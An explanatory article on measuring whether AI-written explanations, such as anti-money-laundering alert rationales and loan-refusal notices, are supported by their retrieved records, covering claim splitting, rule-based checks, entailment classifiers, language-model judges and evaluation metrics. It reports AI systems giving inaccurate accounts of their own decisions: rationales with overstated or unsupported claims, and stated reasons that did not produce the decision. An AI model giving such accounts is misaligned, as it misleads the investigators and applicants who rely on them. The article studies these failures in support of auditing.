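# Scoring whether AI-written explanations are supported by their evidence, and using the scores to choose what to review or audit

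## What the scores measure

Many AI systems now look up records, make or recommend a decision, and write a short explanation for someone who has to act on the decision or is accountable for it. A *support score* is a number for how much of the explanation the records support. A *scorer* (a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a language model) produces the score by comparing each statement in the explanation with the records and giving a verdict on it. A bank or other lender can then use the verdicts to choose which explanations to release and which a person should review first.

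A high score indicates that the records support the explanation. It does not show that the records are correct or that the reasons in the explanation played any part in the decision.

### From records to explanation

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for material on the question and a language model then writes its answer with that material as part of its input. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes some systems in which the model writes the answer first and a separate search then attaches sources, and others in which the model cites the documents as it writes.

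In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system of the second kind for anti-money-laundering alerts, which a bank's monitoring software raises about unusual transactions. Retrieval software filters the bank's material by customer, time window and type of alert, then ranks what remains by relevance to produce a compact bundle of policy paragraphs, customer details, transactions and notes from earlier cases. Each item is a *record*, a piece of retrieved evidence with a stable identifier. A language model reads the bundle and returns a recommendation (dismiss, monitor or escalate) and a rationale that must cite records for its main claims. Finally, the software changes a fact, for instance by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checks whether the recommendation and rationale change to match.

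Neither retrieval nor a demand for citations guarantees that the text agrees with the records. The model draws on both the retrieved material and what it learned in training, and its prose is equally smooth either way. It may miscopy a figure, drop a "may", or add a motive that no record contains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, covers the related problem of explanations that are fluent, coherent and persuasive but fail to capture the computations behind the output. In a bank, a plausible but incorrect rationale can become a compliance issue once it influences a decision, as Torres and colleagues point out.

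### An invented bank alert

Suppose that a bank's monitoring software raises an alert on the account of a restaurant owner. The AI system retrieves four records:

- R1, a transaction table: nine cash deposits from 3 to 14 March, each between $8,900 and $9,800, with a total of $84,300.
- R2, a customer profile: the customer owns a restaurant, and the bank expects cash deposits of up to $60,000 a month.
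- R3, a policy paragraph: repeated deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold "may indicate" structuring, which means splitting deposits to avoid a report.
- R4, a case note: the bank closed an earlier, similar alert after the owner showed till receipts.

The system recommends that an investigator look into the alert. Its explanation contains six *claims*. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own.

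| Claim | Relevant records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| C1: Nine cash deposits totalled $84,300. | R1 | Supported |
| C2: Each deposit was below the $10,000 threshold. | R1, R3 | Supported |
| C3: The total is about 40% above the expected monthly volume. | R1, R2 | Supported |
| C4: The pattern proves structuring. | R1, R3 | Overstated |
| C5: The owner is laundering criminal proceeds. | None that establishes it | Unsupported jump |
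| C6: No earlier alert had an innocent explanation. | R4 | Contradicted |

C1 can be read directly from the transaction table, and C2 can be checked by looking only at the largest deposit. Checking C3 requires two records and a division. The deposits exceed the expected monthly maximum by 40.5%, since 84,300 / 60,000 = 1.405.

US rules show why C4 goes too far. Banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one business day (the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)). In FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau and four banking regulators say that transactions count as structuring only if the person conducts them in order to evade the report. A table of amounts does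 not record that purpose. FinCEN and the regulators add that deposits at or near the threshold do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious activity report. R1 and R3 do support the weaker claim that "the pattern may indicate structuring." C4 is therefore an *overstatement*, a claim that has some support but is worded more strongly or broadly than the records allow.

C5 has no such core. It is an *unsupported jump*, a step from supported claims to a conclusion that they do not establish, and proving C4 would not change that. An owner who splits lawful takings to avoid paperwork commits an offence, but the takings are still lawful. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives some idea of how often the inference fails. The auditors randomly sampled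 investigations in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized assets, mainly on suspicion of structuring, in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In 278 of the sampled investigations, they could establish whether illegal activity was involved. In 252 of those (91%), they found no evidence of an illegal source of funds or of any illegal activity beyond the alleged structuring, though investigators did identify tax violations in 21 of the 252. Most of the 252 cases concerned businesses that handle cash, such as restaurants. The 91% figure is not a rate for bank alerts in general, because investigators had selected these cases for seizure and some prosecutors' offices favoured quick seizures, but it is still a strong reason not to infer laundering from a deposit pattern.

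C6 fails in another way, because R4 shows it to be false. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contradiction from missing support by labeling each pair of response sentence and source sentence +1 for support, −1 for contradiction and 0 for irrelevance. Many earlier scorers had only two labels, so they grouped claims that a record refutes with claims that no record addresses. These claims need different responses, because a further search might find evidence for an unsupported claim, whereas the file already contains evidence against C6.

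### Four questions about a claim

The verdicts in the table concern the records only. A reader who wants to rely on an explanation has four questions to ask of each claim in it:

1. Do the records support it?
2. Does its wording match the strength of that support?
3. Is it the real reason for the decision?
4. Is it true of the world?

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google gave an early formal treatment of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They call a statement *s* attributable to identified sources if two conditions hold. The system must supply some part *P* of a body of documents along with the statement, and a generic hearer must be willing, "with a chosen level of confidence", to affirm "According to *P*, *s*". In the bank alert, anyone would accept "According to R1, nine cash deposits totalled $84,300", but a careful reader would refuse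 "According to R3, the pattern proves structuring".

The test works only on a statement that makes sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" has to become "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" before anybody can check it. A source that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968) supports this statement without giving his age, because the definition permits reasoning steps such as arithmetic. C3 passes for the same reason. In a harder example, also from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these up to get 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if they know that those three films make up the trilogy. Almost every judgement of support relies on some background knowledge, and people who label claims have to agree on how much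 to allow.

A claim can lack support even when nothing else is wrong with it. Suppose the language model had learned of the restaurant owner's conviction for tax fraud from an accurate news story in its training data, and that this changed its recommendation. The sentence "the owner has a conviction for tax fraud" would be true, moderate in tone and a real reason for the decision, but the investigator could not check it from the file because the file would contain no record of the conviction.

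True but unsupported answers seem to be common in Google's AI-written search summaries. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports on an analysis that the start-up Oumi did for the New York Times, covering 4,326 Google searches. Oumi scored correctness and support separately, using one language model to judge whether each answer was correct and another to judge whether the cited sources supported each sentence. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify through the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%. Google objects that the study has "serious holes". The standard for support was also strict. The Miami Herald reports that an answer counted as "ungrounded" if the linked sites did not completely support it, so an answer with one sentence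 that was not fully supported might have been counted.

A claim can be true and still be worded too strongly for its evidence. Suppose the restaurant owner did split the deposits to avoid reports, and the pattern of deposits is why the system recommended escalation. C4 would then be true and would give the real reason, but "proves" would still overstate what R1 and R3 establish. C4 and C5 both fail a strict test of support, but a separate question about wording is useful in practice because they need different fixes. C4 needs only a weaker verb, while C5 has to be removed.

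The third question is the hardest to answer from the text. C1, C2 and C3 could be true, well supported and soberly worded, and still have played no part in the decision. The bank's software might, for example, escalate every customer who has had an alert before, in which case the earlier alert decided the outcome and the arithmetic about deposits had no effect. Wallat and colleagues give the example of two models asked for Germany's capital. One takes the answer from a document that names Berlin and cites it. The other already has the answer from training, finds a document that agrees, and cites that. The two outputs are identical, so reading them can't show which model got its answer from the document.

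US creditors who refuse a loan must send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) conclude in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, from the regulation and its purposes, that the stated reasons must accurately reflect the basis of a model's decision. A notice that listed true and well-documented facts about the applicant would still not meet this requirement if the model had refused the loan on other grounds.

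A claim can also pass on support, wording and reason but still be false, because records contain mistakes. If a clerk entered one of the nine deposits twice, the owner made only eight, and C1 is wrong even though R1 fully supports it. Wallat and colleagues note that a search system can likewise give a wrong answer by correctly citing a document that contains false information. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition and treat source quality as something to measure separately. This separation is sensible because a scorer given only the records cannot detect errors in them, but it means that a bank with poor data can have excellent support scores.

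A single system can score differently on each of these properties. On synthetic alerts, Torres and colleagues report 0.98 for citation validity, 0.88 for evidence support, and 0.76 for the test in which the software changes a fact and checks whether the decision and rationale change to match. Citation validity alone would therefore give too favorable a view of the explanations.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

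Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" for the first of the four questions, and much of it uses the word for the third. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both senses. In research on text generation, an output is faithful if it agrees with the input or is supported by it. In research on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The survey adds that many researchers confuse the two.

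According to arc42, an online catalogue of software qualities, Microsoft and Google use "groundedness" for agreement with the supplied sources, while Amazon uses "faithfulness" for nearly the same property. Shanklin and colleagues use "faithfulness" quite differently, for how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour on a particular input. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A high "faithfulness" score in a vendor's report may therefore give no information about why the system decided as it did.

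From here on, *support* means that the records alone establish a claim, whatever term a paper uses for this. *Decision faithfulness* means that the stated reasons actually produced the decision. The word "faithfulness" appears by itself only in titles and in researchers' names for their own measures.

### Terms for judging a scorer

One text *entails* another if a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. R1 entails C1. R1 and R3 together do not entail C4, because a reader can accept both and still think the owner simply takes the cash to the bank whenever the till is full. This standard is stricter than the "According to" test, in which the evaluator chooses how confident the hearer must be.

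The other terms describe how well a scorer performs. Suppose a scorer rates how suspect each claim looks, and gives C1 0.10, C2 0.05, C3 0.60, C4 0.50, C5 0.90 and C6 0.70. The faulty claims are C4, C5 and C6. If the scorer *flags*, or marks as suspected faults, all claims above 0.65, it flags C5 and C6.

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here two out of two. *Recall* is the share of faulty items that the scorer flags, here two out of three, because it misses C4. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 catches C4 but also flags the sound claim C3, which raises recall to three out of three and lowers precision to three out of four. Chu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to find contradictions without giving it any worked examples. Its precision was 91%, but its recall was 49%, meaning it missed about half of the contradictions present.

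*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Three faulty and three sound claims make nine pairs. The scorer above ranks eight of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89; its one error is ranking C3 as more suspect than C4. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing scorers but also means it can't show how many flags a bank would have to handle on an ordinary day.

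*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two people each mark 10 of 100 claims as faulty and have five of those in common, they agree on 90 claims. Marking 10 each at random, they would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In the labelling for *ETRACER*, Chu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for whether a sentence is evidence and 0.92 for whether it supports or contradicts. The correction for chance matters most when one label is rare, as contradiction was in their material. The annotators had found 94 contradicting pairs of sentences and 4,565 supporting ones before they wrote additional contradictions themselves.

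## Splitting the explanation into claims and checking names and numbers by rule

Before a scorer can judge the bank's explanation, the bank has to decide which records count as evidence, split the text into claims, and complete each claim so that it makes sense by itself. Mistakes at this stage carry through to every later verdict. A short program that uses no language model can then find some faults, such as a citation to a record that does not exist or a total that appears nowhere in the file.

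### Preparing the records and the claims

The bank should first save the records exactly as the system retrieved them, each under its own identifier, because nobody can repeat a check against a customer profile that a clerk has since updated. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) stores the evidence as a set of labelled items and computes a digest of the set, a short fingerprint that changes whenever an item changes. An auditor can compare digests to confirm that the file is the one the checker used. A program also needs values in separate fields, such as the nine amounts and dates in R1 and the $60,000 in R2. R3 and R4 are prose, so a simple program can confirm that they exist but cannot interpret the "may" in R3.

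The next step is to split the answer into claims. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which software splits the answer into sentences and a language model splits each sentence into claims. The model must keep negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may". Each claim keeps a pointer to its sentence so that the software can highlight a faulty claim in the original text. The splitting model is not given the records, because it might otherwise word the claims to fit the evidence.

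A splitting model can also correct a mistake in the explanation without anyone noticing. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to copy every claim exactly as written, even if it looks implausible or contradictory. If the model reworded C6 as "an earlier alert had no innocent explanation on file", the scorer would judge a sentence that the investigator never reads.

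Many claims then need context restored. C3 refers to "the total", which is unclear without C1. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a splitter called Claimify that adds such context in square brackets, so C3 would become "The total [of the nine cash deposits] is about 40% above the expected monthly volume." The brackets show which words the splitter inferred. If a sentence has several possible readings, Claimify uses the surrounding text to choose one, but only if a group of readers would probably agree. Otherwise it sets the whole sentence aside. A bank should count the ambiguity itself as a fault, since an investigator cannot act on "they did this before" without knowing who "they" are.

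Readers can't easily tell whether a claim has enough context. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulation. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search could turn up his opposition to regulation in health care and lead a checker to call the claim false. They therefore test each claim with and without the missing context to see whether the verdict changes. With Google as the source of evidence, it changed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. Using a fixed file reduces the problem because no search brings in unrelated material, but if the file covers several months, a claim about March that lost its date could still be checked against the wrong month.

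The last preparatory step is to mark sentences that no record could confirm or refute, such as "This case deserves prompt attention." People do not always agree on which sentences these are. When three annotators labelled sentences for Metropolitansky and Larson, their agreement after correction for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round. Claimify removes uncheckable material, but it is safer for a bank to keep it visible and marked, because a sentence that the scorer skipped can still influence the investigator.

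Splitters also leave out statements that a scorer could have checked. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. VeriScore's claims followed from the source text 99% of the time but covered only 56% of the checkable information. Claimify's claims followed from the text equally often and covered 88%. The scorer can't catch a false statement that the splitter leaves out, so the bank needs to compare the list of claims with the full text as well as check each claim.

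### Sentences or smaller claims

Claim-by-claim scoring in its current form goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had language models write short biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each), and had people check every fact against Wikipedia. The score of a text is a simple share:

FActScore = number of atomic facts that the source supports / number of atomic facts in the text

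The 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. Its estimates for whole systems were within two percentage points of the human scores.

The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they meet these conditions fairly well, but a bank file meets them less well. The bank's explanation scores 3/6, or 50%, with the number of deposits counting as much as an accusation of money laundering.

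Min and colleagues checked units smaller than a sentence because a single sentence often mixes supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed the two. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes and checks technical reports, also uses smaller claims to avoid verdicts of "partial support". In the bank alert, the sentence "Nine cash deposits totalled $84,300, which proves structuring" would fail if checked as a whole, and the reviewer would not learn that the arithmetic is right. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also reports, in an error analysis, that statements with several parts, when left whole, sometimes passed even though the evidence supported only some of the parts.

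Chu and colleagues nevertheless keep the sentence as their unit. They argue that splitting sentences introduces errors and produces pieces that don't match the way people read. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim that California banned plastic bags can be split until one of the pieces is "California exists".

The most damaging splitting error is the loss of a qualifier. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A splitter that looks for the smallest facts returns "France has a population of 64.5 million", without the year or the exclusion. A checker with a figure for the whole of France would then reject a claim that was correct as written. *TriQua* keeps the core statement and attaches each qualifier as a part that the checker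 can mark separately, so a wrong year doesn't affect how the other parts are marked. *AtomEval* (2026) lists the kinds of modifier that change whether a claim is true: negation, time, place, quantity, comparison, order, and words of exclusivity such as "only".

For the bank, the qualifier most at risk is "may". Suppose the system correctly wrote, "The pattern may indicate structuring." If the splitter returned "The pattern indicates structuring", the scorer would report an overstatement that the explanation does not contain. If the splitter changed "proves" to "suggests", the scorer would miss a real overstatement. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) gives some reason to expect the first error in particular. It studied AI agents that condense their notes into stored facts and found that condensing removed hedges with several different models.

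### How much splitting helps

Recent splitters usually stay close to the text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that were not self-contained. Metropolitansky and Larson found more variation among the methods they compared, with between 89% and 99% of claims following from the source text. If errors were independent, an explanation with six claims would contain at least one that didn't follow from the source about 6% of the time at the 99% rate and about half the time at the 89% rate. Faithfulness can also be lower on harder material. Liu and colleagues found that all three of their splitters were at least 99% faithful on biographies, but on longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, one that allows only subject–relation–object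 facts fell to between 91% and 93%.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) showed that the FActScore of the same text changes with the splitting method, so scores from different splitters are not comparable. It recommends discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support. This removes claims the splitter invented, but not claims that lost a qualifier and still follow from the sentence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting preserves truth.

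Splitting also doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) set out to explain why some studies had reported gains and others losses. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues got their best results on short claims without splitting. With one model, direct checking scored 87.6 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 83.5 for their own method. Each test claim came with its evidence, as in a bank file, so the checker did not need to split claims to search for evidence. Splitting lowered accuracy partly because rejecting one piece meant rejecting the whole claim.

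Rigid templates reduce accuracy the most. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and judge each part separately. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 27.6 percentage points compared with a direct check. Rechecking the evidence with the full claim in view recovered about half of the accuracy lost across the cases where splitting had hurt. Two other studies help explain why splitting has had mixed results. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each small claim came with its own evidence, but not when every small claim came with the same evidence as the original. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers can work best on claims of a different size from those that FActScore's method produces.

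The main reason to split a bank's explanation is therefore practical, because a reviewer needs to know that the problem is the word "proves" and not the total. It makes sense to split only as far as the reviewer needs, to attach to each claim the records it relies on, and to check the full sentence again before accepting a verdict on one of its parts.

### Four checks without a language model

Gupta's VERITYGATE shows how much a program can do with claims in a fixed format. In his test case, an optimisation program chooses one to three credit cards to suit a household's spending, and a language model explains the choice. The model must return each claim with a declared type and with lists of the records it cites, the entities it names and the numbers it uses. The program then applies four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

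1. *Record:* every cited identifier exists in the evidence.
2. *Entity:* every listed card, spending category or currency is on the list of allowed names.
3. *Number:* every listed number matches a number in the evidence, character for character. The whole numbers 0 to 3 always pass.
4. *Type:* the claim cites the kind of record that its type requires. A claim that compares two cards, for example, must cite a record of which card earns most in a category.

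A claim that fails any test does not reach the user. In one example the model gave a card's cashback rate as 4%, and the number test rejected the claim because no 4 appeared in the evidence. The tests take about nine millionths of a second for an explanation with 14 claims, which is negligible compared with the time the language model takes.

Gupta created 50 spending profiles, gave each of them three goals, and had three models explain each result. This made 450 cases. Each model wrote one explanation with the full evidence and one with only a short summary of the result, for a total of 900. He then ran the whole set again with one repair pass, in which the software returned the error messages to the model and asked for a corrected list of claims. The results for explanations written with the full evidence were:

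| Model | Claims rejected, no repair | Claims rejected, one repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 → 6.67 |

Repair helped the weakest model most. The improvement in Llama's rejection rate is small enough to be chance, and a second pass on Sonnet brought no clear gain. For Llama and Sonnet, repair left fewer passing claims per explanation, so users would have received less information. A rejection rate can mislead without the number of passing claims. For example, without repair, GPT-4o-mini had a lower rejection rate (73.9%) when it saw only the summary, but it also produced fewer passing claims.

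These rates, including the 80.3% for GPT-4o-mini, are the shares of claims that broke at least one formal rule, not hallucination rates. Most of the failures concerned the type of record cited. After repair, the type test accounted for 97.0% of rejected claims for GPT-4o-mini, 98.7% for Llama and all 841 for Sonnet. Only one of Sonnet's rejected claims also had a number error. The original prompt had not told the models which type of claim needed which type of record. In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 claims that failed the type test cited something, but not the required type of record. For example, a claim about a card's annual fee could be accurate and still fail because it cited the record of the best card for groceries.

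A wrong citation is still a problem for a reader who tries to follow it. Gupta showed three people 25 claims that had failed the type test, without telling them the program's verdict. For 22 of the claims, a majority judged that the cited records did not reasonably support the claim.

The other three tests did worse in a similar comparison. Three people judged whether every name and number in 25 claims appeared in the evidence. Ten of the claims had passed the program's tests, and 15 had failed on records, entities or numbers. The majority judgment matched the program's result on only half of the claims that could be compared. All three people accepted four claims that the program had rejected, and most of those rejections came from number formats, with the model listing 2400.0 where the evidence had 2400.00. Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would easily prevent false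 rejections of this kind.

In a more serious failure, the program passed one claim that referred to "general purchases", which was not an allowed name. The model had left the claim's lists of names and numbers empty, so the program had nothing to check. A safer design would extract names and numbers from the sentence itself and reject any claim whose lists omit any of them.

The number rule has two further weaknesses. First, it compares each number with all the numbers in the evidence without checking what the number measures. In the bank alert, "The deposits totalled $60,000 and the bank expected up to $84,300" would pass, even though the two figures are swapped. Second, the numbers 0 to 3 always pass, so "The customer made three deposits" would pass whatever the actual number of deposits. Tying each number to a field or a calculation would fix both weaknesses. *SoK* describes a system of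 this kind, VeriFin, which links financial claims to companies' filings and tests them with a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

### Checking which factors an explanation names

Some explanations describe how a model weighed its inputs, and a program can check those as well. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that predicts whether a borrower will default. Two standard attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how far each factor, such as income or loan size, raised or lowered the predicted risk. A small language model, Microsoft's phi-2, receives the four factors with the largest combined estimates and writes a short rationale. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on the result:

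- *Membership:* was every factor in the rationale among those supplied?
- *Direction:* does the rationale have each factor raising or lowering the risk as the estimates do?
- *Coverage:* does the rationale name the largest factor?

They applied the checks to a 34-year-old renter with an income of $92,000 who had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system put the risk of default at 94%. The rationale attributed this to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans. According to the estimates, age, income and the venture had all lowered the risk, so the rationale gave the wrong direction of effect for three of its four factors. Age was also not among the four factors supplied. The rationale omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect and is the obvious concern when a loan equals a year's income.

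The text was fluent and gave the correct overall risk level, so a casual reader would probably have accepted it. The prompt had told the model to translate the supplied factors without drawing its own inferences, and the software always chose the most likely next word. The output was still wrong, although these precautions made it repeatable. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the model relied on common beliefs about credit, such as the idea that ventures are risky. They recommend running the checks on every rationale and using a fixed template when a check fails.

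This is a single case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The estimates used as the reference are also uncertain. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but not reliably on their order. Across 100 applicants, income pushed the risk in its more common direction only 53% of the time, so a program has to check direction against each applicant's own estimate rather than a general rule that a high income lowers risk.

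Similar rules work in medicine. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses a language model to extract claims from reports on patients and a program to check the direction and ranking of each factor. The program also flags any claim that relies on a test the patient never had. While labelling reports, the researchers also found the opposite error, where a report states that a test result was unavailable when it was in the file. They call this "false absence".

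### The rules applied to the bank alert

Suppose the bank adopts Gupta's four tests, with its own rules for what each type of claim must cite. A claim about amounts must cite the transaction table, a claim about a suspicious pattern must cite the table and a policy paragraph, and a claim about earlier alerts must cite a case note. A claim about where the money came from must cite a record of its source. Suppose also that the language model fills in its lists completely and cites the records most relevant to each claim.

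| Claim | Result under the four tests | Verdict from reading the records |
|---|---|---|
| C1: total of $84,300 | Pass | Supported |
| C2: each deposit below $10,000 | Pass | Supported |
| C3: about 40% above expected volume | Fail: no record contains 40% | Supported |
| C4: the pattern proves structuring | Pass | Overstated |
| C5: the owner is laundering proceeds | Depends on the declared type | Unsupported jump |
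| C6: no earlier innocent explanation | Pass | Contradicted |

The rules work best on C1. If the model had written $94,300, the claim would have failed the number test because that figure is not in the file. A reviewer who skimmed the explanation could easily have missed the wrong digit.

C3 fails because exact matching recognises only numbers already in the file. The program should instead calculate the percentage from R1 and R2 and accept "about 40%" if it is within a stated tolerance of the result. C2 also needs a comparison of amounts, because the number test shows only that $10,000 appears in R3.

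C6 passes because it cites R4, which exists and is a case note, even though R4 shows the claim to be false. This error is similar to the false absence in the dementia reports. If the bank stored the outcome of every closed alert in a separate field, a program could search that field to check any claim that no such case existed. Because the outcome is recorded only in the prose of a note, a person or a model has to read it.

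The result for C5 depends on how the language model classifies its own claim. If the model labels C5 as a claim about the source of the money, the type test rejects it because the file has no record of that source. If the model labels it as a suspicious pattern and cites R1 and R3, the same sentence passes. The bank should therefore have a separate program or model assign the types.

C4 passes every test even with these improvements. The records it cites exist, "structuring" appears in the policy paragraph, it has no numbers to compare, and its citations are of the right kind. The bank could not fix this by banning the word "proves", because "The owner structured the deposits" is the same accusation without that word. A scorer can reject either sentence only by comparing its meaning with what R1 and R3 establish.

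## Judging whether the records support a claim

Researchers have built three main kinds of scorer for claims, such as C4, that pass fixed-rule checks. The first counts the words shared by the claim and the record, the second is a classifier trained on labelled pairs of texts, and the third is a general language model that receives the claim and the records and returns a verdict.

### Word overlap

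The oldest scorers measure the share of words or phrases that a claim and a record have in common. ROUGE, a family of measures for comparing summaries, works this way. The calculation needs no model and takes very little computation, but shared vocabulary is poor evidence of support. "Repeated deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold never indicate structuring" shares ten of its eleven words with R3 but means the opposite. C3 is correct but shares few words with R1 or R2. Yu and colleagues give a real example. A news report counted 100 people with an illness, 95 of them passengers and five of them crew. A language model turned this into "100 passengers and 5 crew", a false statement made up entirely of words and numbers from the source.

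Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, refine the idea. Their software picks out each name, number and noun phrase in an answer, finds the most relevant passage in the evidence, and computes three values:

- *Identity* is 1 if the phrase appears in the passage, and otherwise depends on how many words the two share.
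- *Semantic similarity* compares two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
- *Consistency* is the count of numbers that appear in both texts divided by the count that appear in either.

Semantic similarity can match "cash paid in" with "deposits", but it also gives a high score to "proves structuring" and "may indicate structuring", because the two phrases have the same subject. The consistency value is 1/1 for C2 and R3 because both contain the single number 10,000, although R3 has no information about this customer's deposits. The value is 0/2 for C3 and R2 because C3 contains 40 and R2 contains 60,000, although C3 is correct.

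To weed out accidental matches, the software repeats the calculation after small changes, such as stripping punctuation or removing the strongest passage, and treats a phrase as risky if its support drops. Stripping punctuation is a sensible test, but removing the strongest passage is less suitable for a bank file, which often has only one record of a fact. For example, C1 is sound, but it would be treated as risky because R1 is its only support. Jia and colleagues use these values mainly to label training data for a language model, which then does the checking. The AUROC was 0.88 with LLaMA2-13B, an old open model.

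### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained on many pairs of texts, each labeled for whether the first text supports the second. It reads a record and a claim together and returns either a probability for each label or a single score. For example, HHEM, from the software company Vectara, returns a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Such classifiers are often small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, and each check takes one pass through the model.

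*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) outlines the history of methods for checking claims against records. Trained classifiers overtook measures of word overlap around 2020. Developers later combined several models, and then used large language models to write training examples, as in *MiniCheck*.

Older classifiers typically err by missing faulty text. Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's classifier on two collections of AI-written answers in which people had marked the faults. On one collection, every answer it flagged was faulty, but it missed 73% of the faulty answers. On the other, 89% of the answers it flagged were faulty, and it missed 39% of the faulty ones. The classifier scored each answer as a whole, so the true claims in an answer may have outweighed a false one. Checking one claim at a time might work better. A reviewer also can't tell from a score alone what is wrong with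 an answer.

Bai and colleagues trained two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, to return the relevant evidence, the type of error, a justification and a corrected sentence. Language models generated the 15,660 training examples by writing accurate text from news and encyclopedia articles, then inserting a chosen error, such as a swapped name or a reversed cause and effect. On 519 hand-checked examples built in the same way, the two trained models averaged 91% and 92% accuracy across the error types. The best result for a general model was 65%, from GPT-4o with one worked example. GPT-5 reached 49%.

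Much of that lead probably arose because the test examples shared the categories and style of the training examples. On FRANK, an older collection of faults in machine-written summaries, the Qwen version scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%. A bank that trains a classifier on faults it inserted itself should therefore test the classifier on faults its own system produced.

### Language models as judges

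A language model used as a judge receives the claim, the records and an instruction that defines the possible labels. It returns a label, usually with the passages it relied on and a short reason. It needs no special training, and the bank can change the standard by editing the instruction. It costs more to run than a small classifier, but the cost is still modest. Yu and colleagues paid $27.93 to check 2,675 answers with GPT-4o mini, or about one cent each, even though their method calls the model many times per answer. Stronger models and longer files would cost more.

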